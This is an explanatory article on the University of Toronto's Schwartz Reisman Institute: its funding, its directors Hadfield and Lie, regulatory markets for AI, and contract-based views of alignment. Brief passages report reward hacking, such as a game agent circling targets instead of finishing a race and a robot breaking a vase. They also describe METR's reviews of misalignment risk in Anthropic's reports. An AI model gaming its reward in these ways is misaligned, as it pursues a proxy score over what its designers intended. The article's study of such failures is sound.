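# The Schwartz Reisman Institute at Toronto: Gillian Hadfield, David Lie and the governance of AI

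## How the institute was founded, funded and led

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society is an interdisciplinary research centre at the University of Toronto. Its members study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other powerful technologies affect society, and they advise governments on how to regulate them. It began in 2019 with a gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, two Canadian business leaders. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, was its first director, and David Lie, a computer security researcher, has led it since July 2024. The institute's work often refers to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people actually want, including what they did not spell out. It also often refers to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones.

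### The gift and its terms

Schwartz and his wife, Reisman, gave the university $100 million through their foundation in March 2019. Schwartz founded the private equity firm Onex, and Reisman was then chief executive of the bookseller Indigo. The university called the gift the largest in its history, according to U of T News' *Landmark $100-million gift to the University of Toronto*.

Much of the publicity concerned the university's plan for a 750,000-square-foot complex, to be built in two phases. BNN Bloomberg (2019) described these as a 12-storey tower of 250,000 square feet, followed by a 20-storey tower twice that size. Mann (2019) reported in *U of T to open AI-focused innovation centre with historic $100M donation* that the institute would be in the smaller tower beside the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research. The larger tower was to house laboratories for regenerative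 medicine, genetics and precision medicine, and both towers were to have room for start-ups.

The $100 million was for the building as well as the institute. Goel and Regehr (2019), in *Appointment of Professor Gillian Hadfield as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute*, wrote that the donation had established the institute and would "also be used to help break ground" on the building, but they gave no figure for either share.

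The gift agreement came with targets, which the university listed in an appendix to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021).

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Publications | 50 papers and one book a year within the first three years; at least 10 publications a year that pair a scholar from the social sciences or humanities with a scientist |
| Affiliated scholars | From 25 to 50 over ten years |
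| Outside funding | $1 million a year by year 3, $1.5 million by the end of year 6, $2 million by the end of year 10 |
| Teaching | One course developed each year |
| Events | Six international speakers a year, with an average audience of 100; 50 local events a year, with an average of 50 |
| Annual conference | 300 registrants, rising to 500 by year 5 |

There is also a ten-year target for publications to grow "from this baseline to 35 per cent". The wording is unclear, but it presumably means an increase of 35 per cent.

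All of these measures count activity, so an institute could meet them without changing any law or reaching a correct conclusion. The leadership seems to have seen the problem, because it added its own measures in the same plan. A much harder one to meet is the number of governance mechanisms inspired by the institute that governments, companies or civil society groups adopt or try out. The leadership allowed five to seven years for that, so results are due between 2026 and 2028. The measure is better than the proposed method of tracking it, which relies partly on counting media mentions.

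Some of the gift targets now look modest. One was to have 50 affiliated scholars by 2029. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research* page lists more than 180 researchers in its community, from over 65 faculties and departments and 28 disciplines, although "community" may well be a looser category than "affiliated". The institute has also hosted more than 100 seminar talks since 2020.

The university holds formal authority over the institute. Its president appoints a Council of Deans, which appoints the director and approves the strategy and budget. In 2020–21 the council had twelve members, all deans, principals or vice-presidents, plus the vice-president for advancement as an invited guest. Neither donor had a seat. The targets give the donors a contractual interest in how much the institute produces, but they don't specify a research subject beyond the broad theme of technology and society.

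### How the institute works

The institute is mostly a network across existing departments, with a small central leadership. Under the director, executive director Monique Crichlow oversees strategy, operations and partnerships. The computer scientist Sheila McIlraith is associate director. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is strategic advisor. David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, both computer scientists who work on AI safety, hold the two endowed Schwartz Reisman Chairs from 2024 to 2029.

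Professors from across the university serve as research leads, who help set the institute's direction and each run projects under its name. In *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects*, the institute announced its leads for 2025–26, who came from fields including computer science, law, psychology and English. Nisarg Shah, who studies algorithmic fairness, set out to write open-source software that condenses a large set of public statements into a short summary, with a mathematical guarantee that the summary represents the people who made them. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht's project was about AI systems that act as therapists, companions and coaches. Avery Slater, from the English department, planned a symposium on AI and play.

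Graduate students join through one-year fellowships. The institute has awarded more than 100 since 2020, worth over $1 million in total, and it chose fifteen fellows for 2026–27. The stipend in the 2026 call was $7,500, which is too little to live on, so a fellowship mainly supplements other income and brings students into the institute's network.

The institute relies on the same people for its policy work. According to its *What's Happening* page, it used the work of 20 affiliated researchers, in fields from computer science to philosophy, for a recent submission to the Canadian government on AI transparency. It also brought in the security writer Bruce Schneier as a visiting senior policy fellow for 2025–26, jointly with the university's school of public policy. The institute and a laboratory at that school surveyed public opinion on AI in 21 countries and 12 languages, collected more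 than 23,000 responses, and published the results in May 2024.

The annual conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, is the clearest example of the method. For the first one, the organisers paired leading technical researchers in AI with scholars from other disciplines to discuss questions that both had reason to care about. They deliberately chose young fields, including computational ethics and cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work with each other and with people. They hoped to start new lines of research.

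Several of the institute's leading figures have ties to the companies whose products it studies. Duvenaud and Grosse were both working at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, when the university named them to their chairs. Grosse is still on its alignment team, and Duvenaud recently finished an extended sabbatical there, according to the institute's *Who We Are* page. The institute's *Advisory Board* page lists Marian Croak, a Google vice president, as a member for 2024–26. The argument for such ties is that companies hold the frontier models, and academics who have never worked there would know much less about them. The drawback is that readers have to keep these affiliations, which the institute does publish, in mind when the researchers advise on regulation.

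### Gillian Hadfield

Hadfield came to AI from the economics of law. She earned an undergraduate degree in economics at Queen's University in Ontario, then a law degree and a doctorate in economics at Stanford. She taught at Berkeley, at Toronto from 1995 to 2000 and at the University of Southern California from 2001 to 2018, then returned to Toronto as a professor of law and strategic management.

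Hadfield's early work was on contracts and the market for lawyers. She argued for changes to the legal system that would lower fees and other barriers for people who go to court without a lawyer. Roughly 80 per cent of litigants do so, according to Vendeville (2019), *Gillian Hadfield appointed inaugural director of U of T’s Schwartz Reisman Institute*. In her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), she argued more broadly that law had fallen behind a global and digital economy, and that societies would have to invent new ways of producing it. She also introduced her scheme for regulatory markets, in which licensed private regulators would compete for business. The 2020 paperback has a new prologue on AI.

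Hadfield told Vendeville about a talk that had shaped her idea of the institute. In it, an art historian explained that the builders of Gothic cathedrals held much of their knowledge in practice rather than in drawings, so it was lost when the masters stopped building. Hadfield connected this with her thinking about how economies pass on know-how. She wanted the institute to encourage similar exchanges between disciplines and to generate new fields of research within ten years.

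The university appointed Gillian Hadfield in July 2019 as director and holder of the Schwartz Reisman Chair, for a term ending on 30 June 2024. She stepped down as director at the end of 2023 and kept the chair until the term ended. According to the University of Toronto's *Prof. Gillian Hadfield* page, she was also a senior policy advisor to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, which includes her whole time as director. The university's news story on her appointment mentioned her OpenAI role.

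Hadfield announced on 3 June 2024 that she would join Johns Hopkins University on 1 July, in its new School of Government and Policy in Washington and in computer science (Hadfield 2024, *Hadfield joining Johns Hopkins University*). According to her *Bio*, she is now Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance there and a part-time visiting researcher at Google, and she keeps an unsalaried affiliation with Toronto's law faculty.

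### David Lie and trusted execution

Kelly Lyons was the institute's interim director until Lie began a four-year term as director in July 2024; Lie named Lyons as his predecessor when he started. Bresge (2023), *Professor David Lie named director of Schwartz Reisman Institute*, is dated 17 June 2023, which is a year too early. The University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* reports the same appointment and says that Hadfield stepped down as director "at the end of last year" and was about to finish her term as chair. She was director through 2023 and her term as chair ended in June 2024, so the announcement dates from June 2024.

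Lie is a professor of electrical and computer engineering with cross-appointments in computer science and law. He was one of the institute's first research leads and worked there with the legal scholar Lisa Austin on privacy, consent and data sharing. He is known for early research that led to modern trusted execution processors.

These chips address the problem of having to trust somebody else's machine. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. A hospital that rents a cloud server to analyse patient records therefore has to trust the cloud company, its staff and anyone who has broken into its systems not to look.

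A trusted execution processor takes that power away from the operator. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory for the customer's program and encrypts the contents with a key that stays inside the processor. If other software tries to read that area, the hardware blocks it, even if that software is the operating system. Before the program receives any secret data, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature over the network and sends the data only if the signature is valid, which shows that a genuine chip is running the expected program.

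The hospital now has to trust the chip and its maker instead of the cloud company. This is a real but incomplete improvement, because the operator still decides when the program runs and where its memory sits, and may be able to watch the encrypted memory change from outside. Patterns in those changes can reveal a secret without anyone breaking the encryption, and much of security research consists of looking for such patterns.

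Lie's laboratory builds working prototypes to find and fix weaknesses in cloud infrastructure, web applications and GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. One of its projects, GPUBreach, won a distinguished paper award in 2026 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

He has argued that AI safety needs the same habits of mind, because AI systems may do things that nobody anticipated. His largest project at the institute applies this idea. It involves 19 researchers at four universities and has $5.6 million over four years from Canada's science research council and the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. The researchers assume that weaknesses in the training data carry through to the trained model and its use, so a check at any single point will miss some of them. The grant averages $1.4 million a year, close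 to the gift agreement's year-six target for all outside funding, though only six of the 19 researchers belong to the institute.

### What changed between the two plans

Hadfield based her plan for 2021–2024 on two questions: how societies can build the technical and legal machinery to keep AI in line with human goals, and how they can stop existing law from needlessly blocking useful AI. The second got nearly as much attention as the first. Examples of the second problem included privacy rules that had kept researchers from using health data during the COVID-19 pandemic, and data-sharing agreements that took months or years to negotiate. The two questions led to four objectives: interdisciplinary research, new fields of study, regulatory innovation, and AI for social good.

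The Schwartz Reisman Institute's plan for 2025–2028, under Lie, has three themes, according to the summary on its *What's Happening* page: safe AI systems, data integrity, and the social impacts of technology. Safety now comes first. The institute used to present data mainly as a resource that outdated rules made inaccessible, while the new theme seems to emphasize whether data is reliable. Regulatory innovation is no longer a separate theme, although policy impact and leadership in AI governance remain among the priorities. In 2021 the institute expected to expand into biotechnology in its second five years, but none of the new themes is about biotechnology, most likely because AI has given the institute more than enough work.

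The shift probably stems partly from who holds the posts. Under the 2021 terms, one person was to be both director and chair, and that person was a lawyer and economist. The university has since separated the roles, giving the director's post to a computer engineer and the chairs to two computer scientists. Lie said on his appointment that a top priority was to make the institute and the university the primary places in Canada, and perhaps the world, for AI safety research. The research leads still come from across the university, so the change in emphasis is at the top. Regulatory markets were among the key directions of the 2021 plan, and Hadfield has continued to develop them at Johns Hopkins.

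## Regulatory markets: licensed private regulators for AI

In a regulatory market, government sets the results it wants, licenses several competing private regulators to achieve them, and requires companies to hire one. Hadfield proposed this for the whole economy in her 2017 book. The version for AI began as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a December 2019 preprint she wrote with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. The fullest account is their 2026 article *Regulatory Markets*, in the law journal *Jurimetrics*.

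### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark start from two failures in how Western governments regulate AI. One is the technical deficit, government's inability to turn public goals into workable technical requirements. Canada's toy safety rules are an example of what they think AI regulation lacks. A soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written anything comparable for a "fair" or "robust" AI system. Statisticians have several measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The European Union's AI Act and the voluntary US framework both ask companies to find and manage their own risks, but neither specifies how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

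Governments expect industry standards bodies to fill in the details of AI regulation. This leaves value choices about AI to companies and those bodies, which creates a democratic deficit. The International Organization for Standardization relies on committees made up mostly of engineers, most of whom work for the companies that will adopt the standards. The public must pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

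They think more open committees would not be enough, because engineers should not be the ones to decide these questions. When the private Franklin Institute produced safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people do not agree on when a hiring algorithm discriminates. Such questions are settled by legislatures and courts, which answer to the public.

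The claim of a technical deficit is probably the weaker of the two. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe a Chinese standard under which a generative model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. A determined government can evidently produce numerical requirements quite fast, but they note that nobody knows how these requirements affect the quality and cost of the systems.

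### How the market would work

The government would first choose outcomes. For self-driving cars, an outcome could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. The government would then license several regulatory service providers, which could be businesses or non-profits. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that its methods achieve the outcomes.

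Every company in the field would have to sign a contract with a licensed provider but could switch providers. Providers would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because they would all have to meet the same public goals to keep their licences.

The regulatory service provider would write the technical requirements and enforce them. Its authority would come partly from the contract and partly from government, which could allow it to collect fines. It might use ordinary written rules and inspections, but the authors hope it would also use new technology. A provider for self-driving cars might collect data directly from the vehicles, use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, and even modify the company's algorithms.

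Government would measure accidents among each provider's clients and could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a provider whose clients had too many.

Under command-and-control regulation, government writes the technical requirements, as Canada does for toys. Under ordinary outcome-based regulation, government sets the required result and each company chooses its own method. In a regulatory market, government still sets the result, but a licensed private regulator chooses the method and can impose it on the company. Government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

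The market is meant to attract money and talent. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety, and they doubt that public agencies could take the financial risks needed to invent new ways of checking AI. If companies had to buy regulatory services, investors could back several approaches at once, and engineers could leave AI companies to start firms that oversee them. The best precedent is in finance, where governments imposed many new reporting rules on banks after the 2008 crisis and private firms built software to help the banks comply. But that software mostly automated rules that governments had already written, which is easier than working out what the rules should be.

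The authors also suggest that private regulators could work across countries that don't agree on rules. In their example, seven regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups equally. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks panels of people to judge test cases, like a jury. A country that distrusted the panels could license only the auditors and the statistical testers, while a country that distrusted training data audits could license only the statistical testers and the regulator that uses panels. A company that hired one of the statistical testers could sell in both countries, although each country might set different targets. Neither government would have to sign a treaty or adopt the other's standards.

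### Bioweapons, and what government can audit

The most detailed example in the article is red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully, to reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and the date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. An expert group would judge applicants against a general principle. In the article's draft of that principle, the testing must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not make non-state actors better at producing toxins on a US government list.

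The experts would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" meant. They would re-examine licensed providers often at first and add more specific requirements as they learned. Hadfield and Clark name METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, as possible providers, along with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Anthropic hired in 2023 to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons.

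Bioweapons are a much harder case for the scheme than car crashes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that government allows 2 crashes per million miles, and that one provider's clients drive 50 million miles in a year. If the provider exactly met the limit, the expected number of crashes would be 100. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 10, the square root of 100, so a total of 130 would be about three standard deviations too high. The provider would have 130 or more crashes in only about one year in 400. Government would therefore have good grounds to act on such a total, as long as it had allowed for differences in where and when the cars were driving.

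Now suppose that the harm is a catastrophe and that government allows 1 per 1,000 model-years, where a model-year is one frontier model in use for one year. A provider oversees 50 model-years, and the models it oversees cause catastrophes at ten times the allowed rate. The expected number of catastrophes is 50 × 1/100 = 0.5, and the probability of seeing none is e^−0.5, or about 61 per cent. A provider that exactly met the limit would see none about 95 per cent of the time. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a provider meets the limit. Government would need about 300 model-years to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the worse provider, and could do so only after a catastrophe.

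To license regulators for preventing rare catastrophes, government would therefore have to judge their methods. It could give every applicant a model with known weaknesses and count how many each applicant found. It could also count smaller failures, such as successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which happen often enough to measure. Someone would still have to judge how well either number predicted a catastrophe. Hadfield and Clark describe their expert group as focusing on outcomes, but "high confidence" is a judgement about the quality of the evidence. The scheme was proposed because government lacks expertise, yet government would need much of that expertise to make this judgement. Hadfield and Clark accept that it would have to hire more technical experts.

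### Objections and replies

Companies might shop for lenient regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark reply that the law had shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them. In a regulatory market, a lenient private regulator could lose its licence, and its competitors would have a reason to expose it.

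Their other cautionary case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which did have a government overseer. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and government inspectors had warned repeatedly before the two fatal crashes that the agency's oversight was inadequate. The authors conclude that government must fund supervision properly. Company fees would cover some of the cost of regulation, but public money would still have to pay for overseeing the regulators.

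These replies depend on how well the audit works. A provider that is lenient about car crashes risks losing its licence, but one that is lenient about catastrophic risks could go unnoticed for decades while its clients enjoy lower costs. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution liked the idea as a libertarian but pressed Hadfield, in the episode *Private Governance*, on how to avoid a race to the bottom. Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discussed the same criticism in *Scaling Laws*.

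Any regulatory system risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In a regulatory market, the private providers can be captured too, because they need their clients' business and might help them cheat. Hadfield and Clark answer that a government with several providers can compare their data and expertise, and so depends less on what the industry tells it. They admit that the model cannot create the political will to regulate. Hadfield and Freedman likewise argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance cannot perform some functions of government.

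The small number of frontier developers is a more serious problem, and the authors partly concede it. They write that if only two or three companies build a certain type of AI, it will be hard to keep several providers in competition, since each needs more than one client. They suggest competition law, limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, and they expect a global market to add clients. These measures may be enough for hiring software or banking. But if five frontier developers shared three providers, a provider could lose half or all of its income when one client left. The right to switch, which is supposed to discipline the provider, would then give the developer power over its own regulator.

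Government might also interfere too much. After a serious accident, legislators could start dictating technical details, and companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with their providers. The scheme would also do little about people who misuse models that anyone can download. The authors think this requires other tools. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses regulatory markets alongside registration regimes, in which developers must report their models to a public authority.

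Hadfield and Clark have both had ties to companies that the scheme would regulate. Both listed OpenAI as an affiliation on the preprint, and Clark is now at Anthropic. The proposal would impose a binding duty on these companies and take some safety decisions away from them, so it isn't an obvious favour to them. But it would also let them choose their regulator, and large developers could afford the fees more easily than small ones. The ties don't refute the arguments, but they are a good reason to want independent evidence.

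### What governments and companies have tried

The institute held a workshop on 15 April 2024 at which 33 experts discussed how to put the model into practice. The institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* lists three areas that they said needed work. Governments need clear goals for safe AI, stronger technical expertise and more responsive processes. The market needs licensing systems, insurance and clear guidance. Pilot projects should test the approach in real settings. The first finding means that governments would have to build some technical expertise before they could start a scheme meant to make up for their lack of it.

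The institute nevertheless wrote that the question was now "not whether this model can work" but how to make it work. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The institute's Canadian example is the telecommunications company TELUS, which worked with Armilla AI on a third-party evaluation of its AI customer service tool in two languages, covering performance, robustness, bias and fairness. The example shows that a company can find a private evaluator when it wants one, but it involved no licence, legal duty or government target, so it tested very little of the regulatory-market model.

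California has gone further, although its law is much weaker than the original bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the bill, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, at first offered developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harms from AI systems certified by an approved private body. By May 2025 it offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the voluntary approach but urged caution about who would certify that companies were acting in good faith.

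By July 2026 the presumption was gone from the bill too. The bill now proposed a state commission to write safety standards, and independent verification organizations, bodies that the government approves to check AI systems against public goals. Its sponsor was Fathom, the organisation where Hadfield's co-author Andrew Freedman works. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven commissioners could know enough about every use of AI. In a letter about a related bill, the chamber and other business groups called the existing AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Hadfield and Clark would presumably reply that nobody will build an industry before it has customers. That is fair, but a legal duty could then take effect before anyone was competent to do the work.

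Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, in a version without the commission. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit is relevant but not conclusive, so it gives a developer much less legal protection than it would have under the 2025 versions. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

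A federal proposal from June 2026 is closer to the model. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verification organization twice a year and give it unredacted records. A federal centre would grant and revoke the licences and review the audits, according to the California Assembly committee's summary. The draft has not become law. The verification organizations would have a narrower job than regulatory service providers, because they would assess each developer's own safety framework instead of writing technical requirements for developers.

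Unlike California, Illinois legally requires independent audits. Under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves time to build auditing expertise.

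But Illinois does not license the auditors, so it cannot revoke a lenient auditor's licence. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with an undemanding safety framework could therefore pass easily, which is another instance of the democratic deficit.

METR's work on Anthropic is an example of private evaluation without a licensing regime. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied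 solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

METR had better terms for two pieces that it published on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public cannot check such conclusions,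 but a licensing agency with access to the redacted evidence could.

A further difficulty is that private regulators have a reason to please the companies that pay them. METR (2026) assessed another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement, which removes that reason, but a whole industry could not run on unpaid work.

None of these arrangements has all the parts of a regulatory market, and none has the government measure whether one private evaluator's clients cause more harm than another's.

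| Arrangement | Standard applied | Who approves the private body | Must companies hire one? | Government's check on the private body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Outcomes set by government | Government, by licence | Yes | Audits results and can revoke the licence |
| TELUS and Armilla | No government standard | Nobody | No | None |
| California SB 813 | The private body's own methods, which it submits to the state | State agency, by designation | No | Can suspend or end the designation |
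| Great American AI Act (draft) | The act, and the adequacy of the developer's framework | Federal centre, by licence | Yes, twice a year | Reviews audits and can revoke the licence |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's own framework, within the law's requirements | Nobody; the law sets conditions | Yes, every year from 2028 | Receives the redacted report |
| METR's October 2026 review | METR's own judgement | Nobody | No | None |

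## Alignment with human values: contracts, norms and registration

Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied her early work on contracts to alignment. In many AI systems, the designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores whatever the system might do, and training teaches the system to score highly. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared this formula to a contract with a worker. Real contracts are incomplete. They don't cover every situation because nobody can foresee every event, drafting terms for unlikely ones costs money, and some of what matters is impossible to prove to a judge. Norms and courts must therefore fill the gaps.

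Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so designers should expect the gaps and plan for them. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling the same targets and never finished the race.

Strong incentives make the gaps worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher divides ten hours a week between test practice and creative problem-solving, and that the benefit to pupils is the product of the hours spent on each. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A bonus for test scores might lead the teacher to spend nine hours on practice and one on problem-solving. Scores would rise, but the benefit to pupils would fall to 9 × 1 = 9. Economists concluded from cases like this that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

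Similarly, engineers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest weakening the reward for speed, and sometimes leaving a measurable goal out altogether.

Others have since extended the argument. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer. The philosopher Travis LaCroix and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took up the analogy in *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020).

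### Why a worker walks round the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrowed their main example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it starts work, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the next room will contain something else that the penalty doesn't cover. A penalty for any change to the surroundings would also discourage the robot from moving boxes.

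A human worker with the same deal, a fee per box and no mention of vases, would walk round the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Her employer counts on this and so doesn't need to list every breakable object. The implied terms also protect her, since nobody will expect her to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

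Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will also have to draw on norms outside the reward function. The robot would have to predict what the community would condemn and treat condemnation as a penalty. Giving it a list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the list would be as incomplete as the contract. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients themselves might believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

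The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Unlike the worker, the robot has no wages or reputation to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this and suggest an artificial counterpart to guilt, a negative weight on any action that the community would judge wrong. But that weight is part of the robot's reward, so if the robot predicts the community's judgments badly, its reward is faulty again.

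The example is also dated, because the 2018 robot had only its reward to guide it, while a current language model has learned from a great deal of text about vases and would probably steer around this one. The harder cases now are norms missing from the training text and systems that have learned a norm but don't act on it.

### Whose norms, and what if they are unjust?

Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell develop the idea in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want AI systems to have normative competence, the ability to notice punishment in a community, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust. Punishment includes mockery, criticism and refusing to do business with someone. They think AI systems should also take part in punishment, because people would have less reason to obey the law if their AI trading partners never objected to lawbreaking.

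The essay addresses whose norms count by referring to "classification institutions", the customs or bodies that settle what a group treats as wrong. A religious group can shun members for immodest dress, but it can't abuse children, because the law limits the group's own rules. In a democracy, the people ultimately control the institutions at the top.

This answer is reasonable for a working democracy but poor for a dictatorship or a democracy with unjust laws. If a community punishes shops for serving customers of every race, a system that accurately predicts punishment has a reason to turn people away because of their race. The authors write about "fair" punishment and "appropriate" institutions, and they want citizens to resist unlawful government decrees. They also invoke Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges what deserves blame, even if nobody blames it. But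 they define normative competence in terms of what a community does punish. The moral content comes from the word "fair", and the theory does not explain how a machine would learn what that means.

Norms also change, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on old children's stories could perpetuate outdated ideas about parenting. Hadfield's approach deals with this fairly well, because the system would watch how people react now. In a talk, *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) criticised attempts to build fixed values or constitutions into AI because norms change. Dissent is harder for her approach to accommodate. Norms often change because a few people break them and put up with the punishment, and millions of AI systems that complied with norms and enforced them would make that more difficult.

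In the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, *Alignment is social*, Hadfield proposes juries to oversee how models behave and suggests training models to justify their actions in ways that stand up in debate. Juries would at least give ordinary people a say, but they have also enforced unjust norms.

### The experiment with a pointless rule

Many norms, such as what colour to wear to a funeral, have no obvious use. Hadfield and her co-authors call these "silly rules". In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues tested whether such rules could help a group enforce the norms that do matter.

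The researchers built a simple two-dimensional world in which simulated agents collect coloured berries. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 time steps, when it cuts the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1. By then an agent has eaten many other berries and has great difficulty working out which one was poisonous. Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at each other.

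The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour. In the third, eating a harmless berry was taboo as well. Agents were rewarded for hitting a marked agent and penalised for hitting an unmarked one.

| Action | Points for the punisher | Points for the target | Total for the group |
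|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing an agent that broke a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Punishing an agent that did not | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Each population had twelve agents, eight of which played at a time in episodes of 1,000 steps. Every agent had its own neural network, which started with random settings and learned by trial and error from the pixels around the agent. There were 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos.

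The agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of taboos, but never without rules. The groups with taboos also ended up with more points, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Surprisingly, groups with the extra, pointless taboo earned more than those with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remain significant after correction for ten comparisons.

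A second taboo helps because it gives agents more practice at punishing, and chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever taboo it broke. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents learn sooner which berries to avoid. To check this, the researchers put single agents in an otherwise empty room with one object. Agents from the groups with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and better at avoiding the poisonous berry.

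Among populations with only the useful taboo, more early punishment was correlated with less poisoning later (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant among populations with two taboos (r = −0.39), so the evidence for the mechanism is good but uneven.

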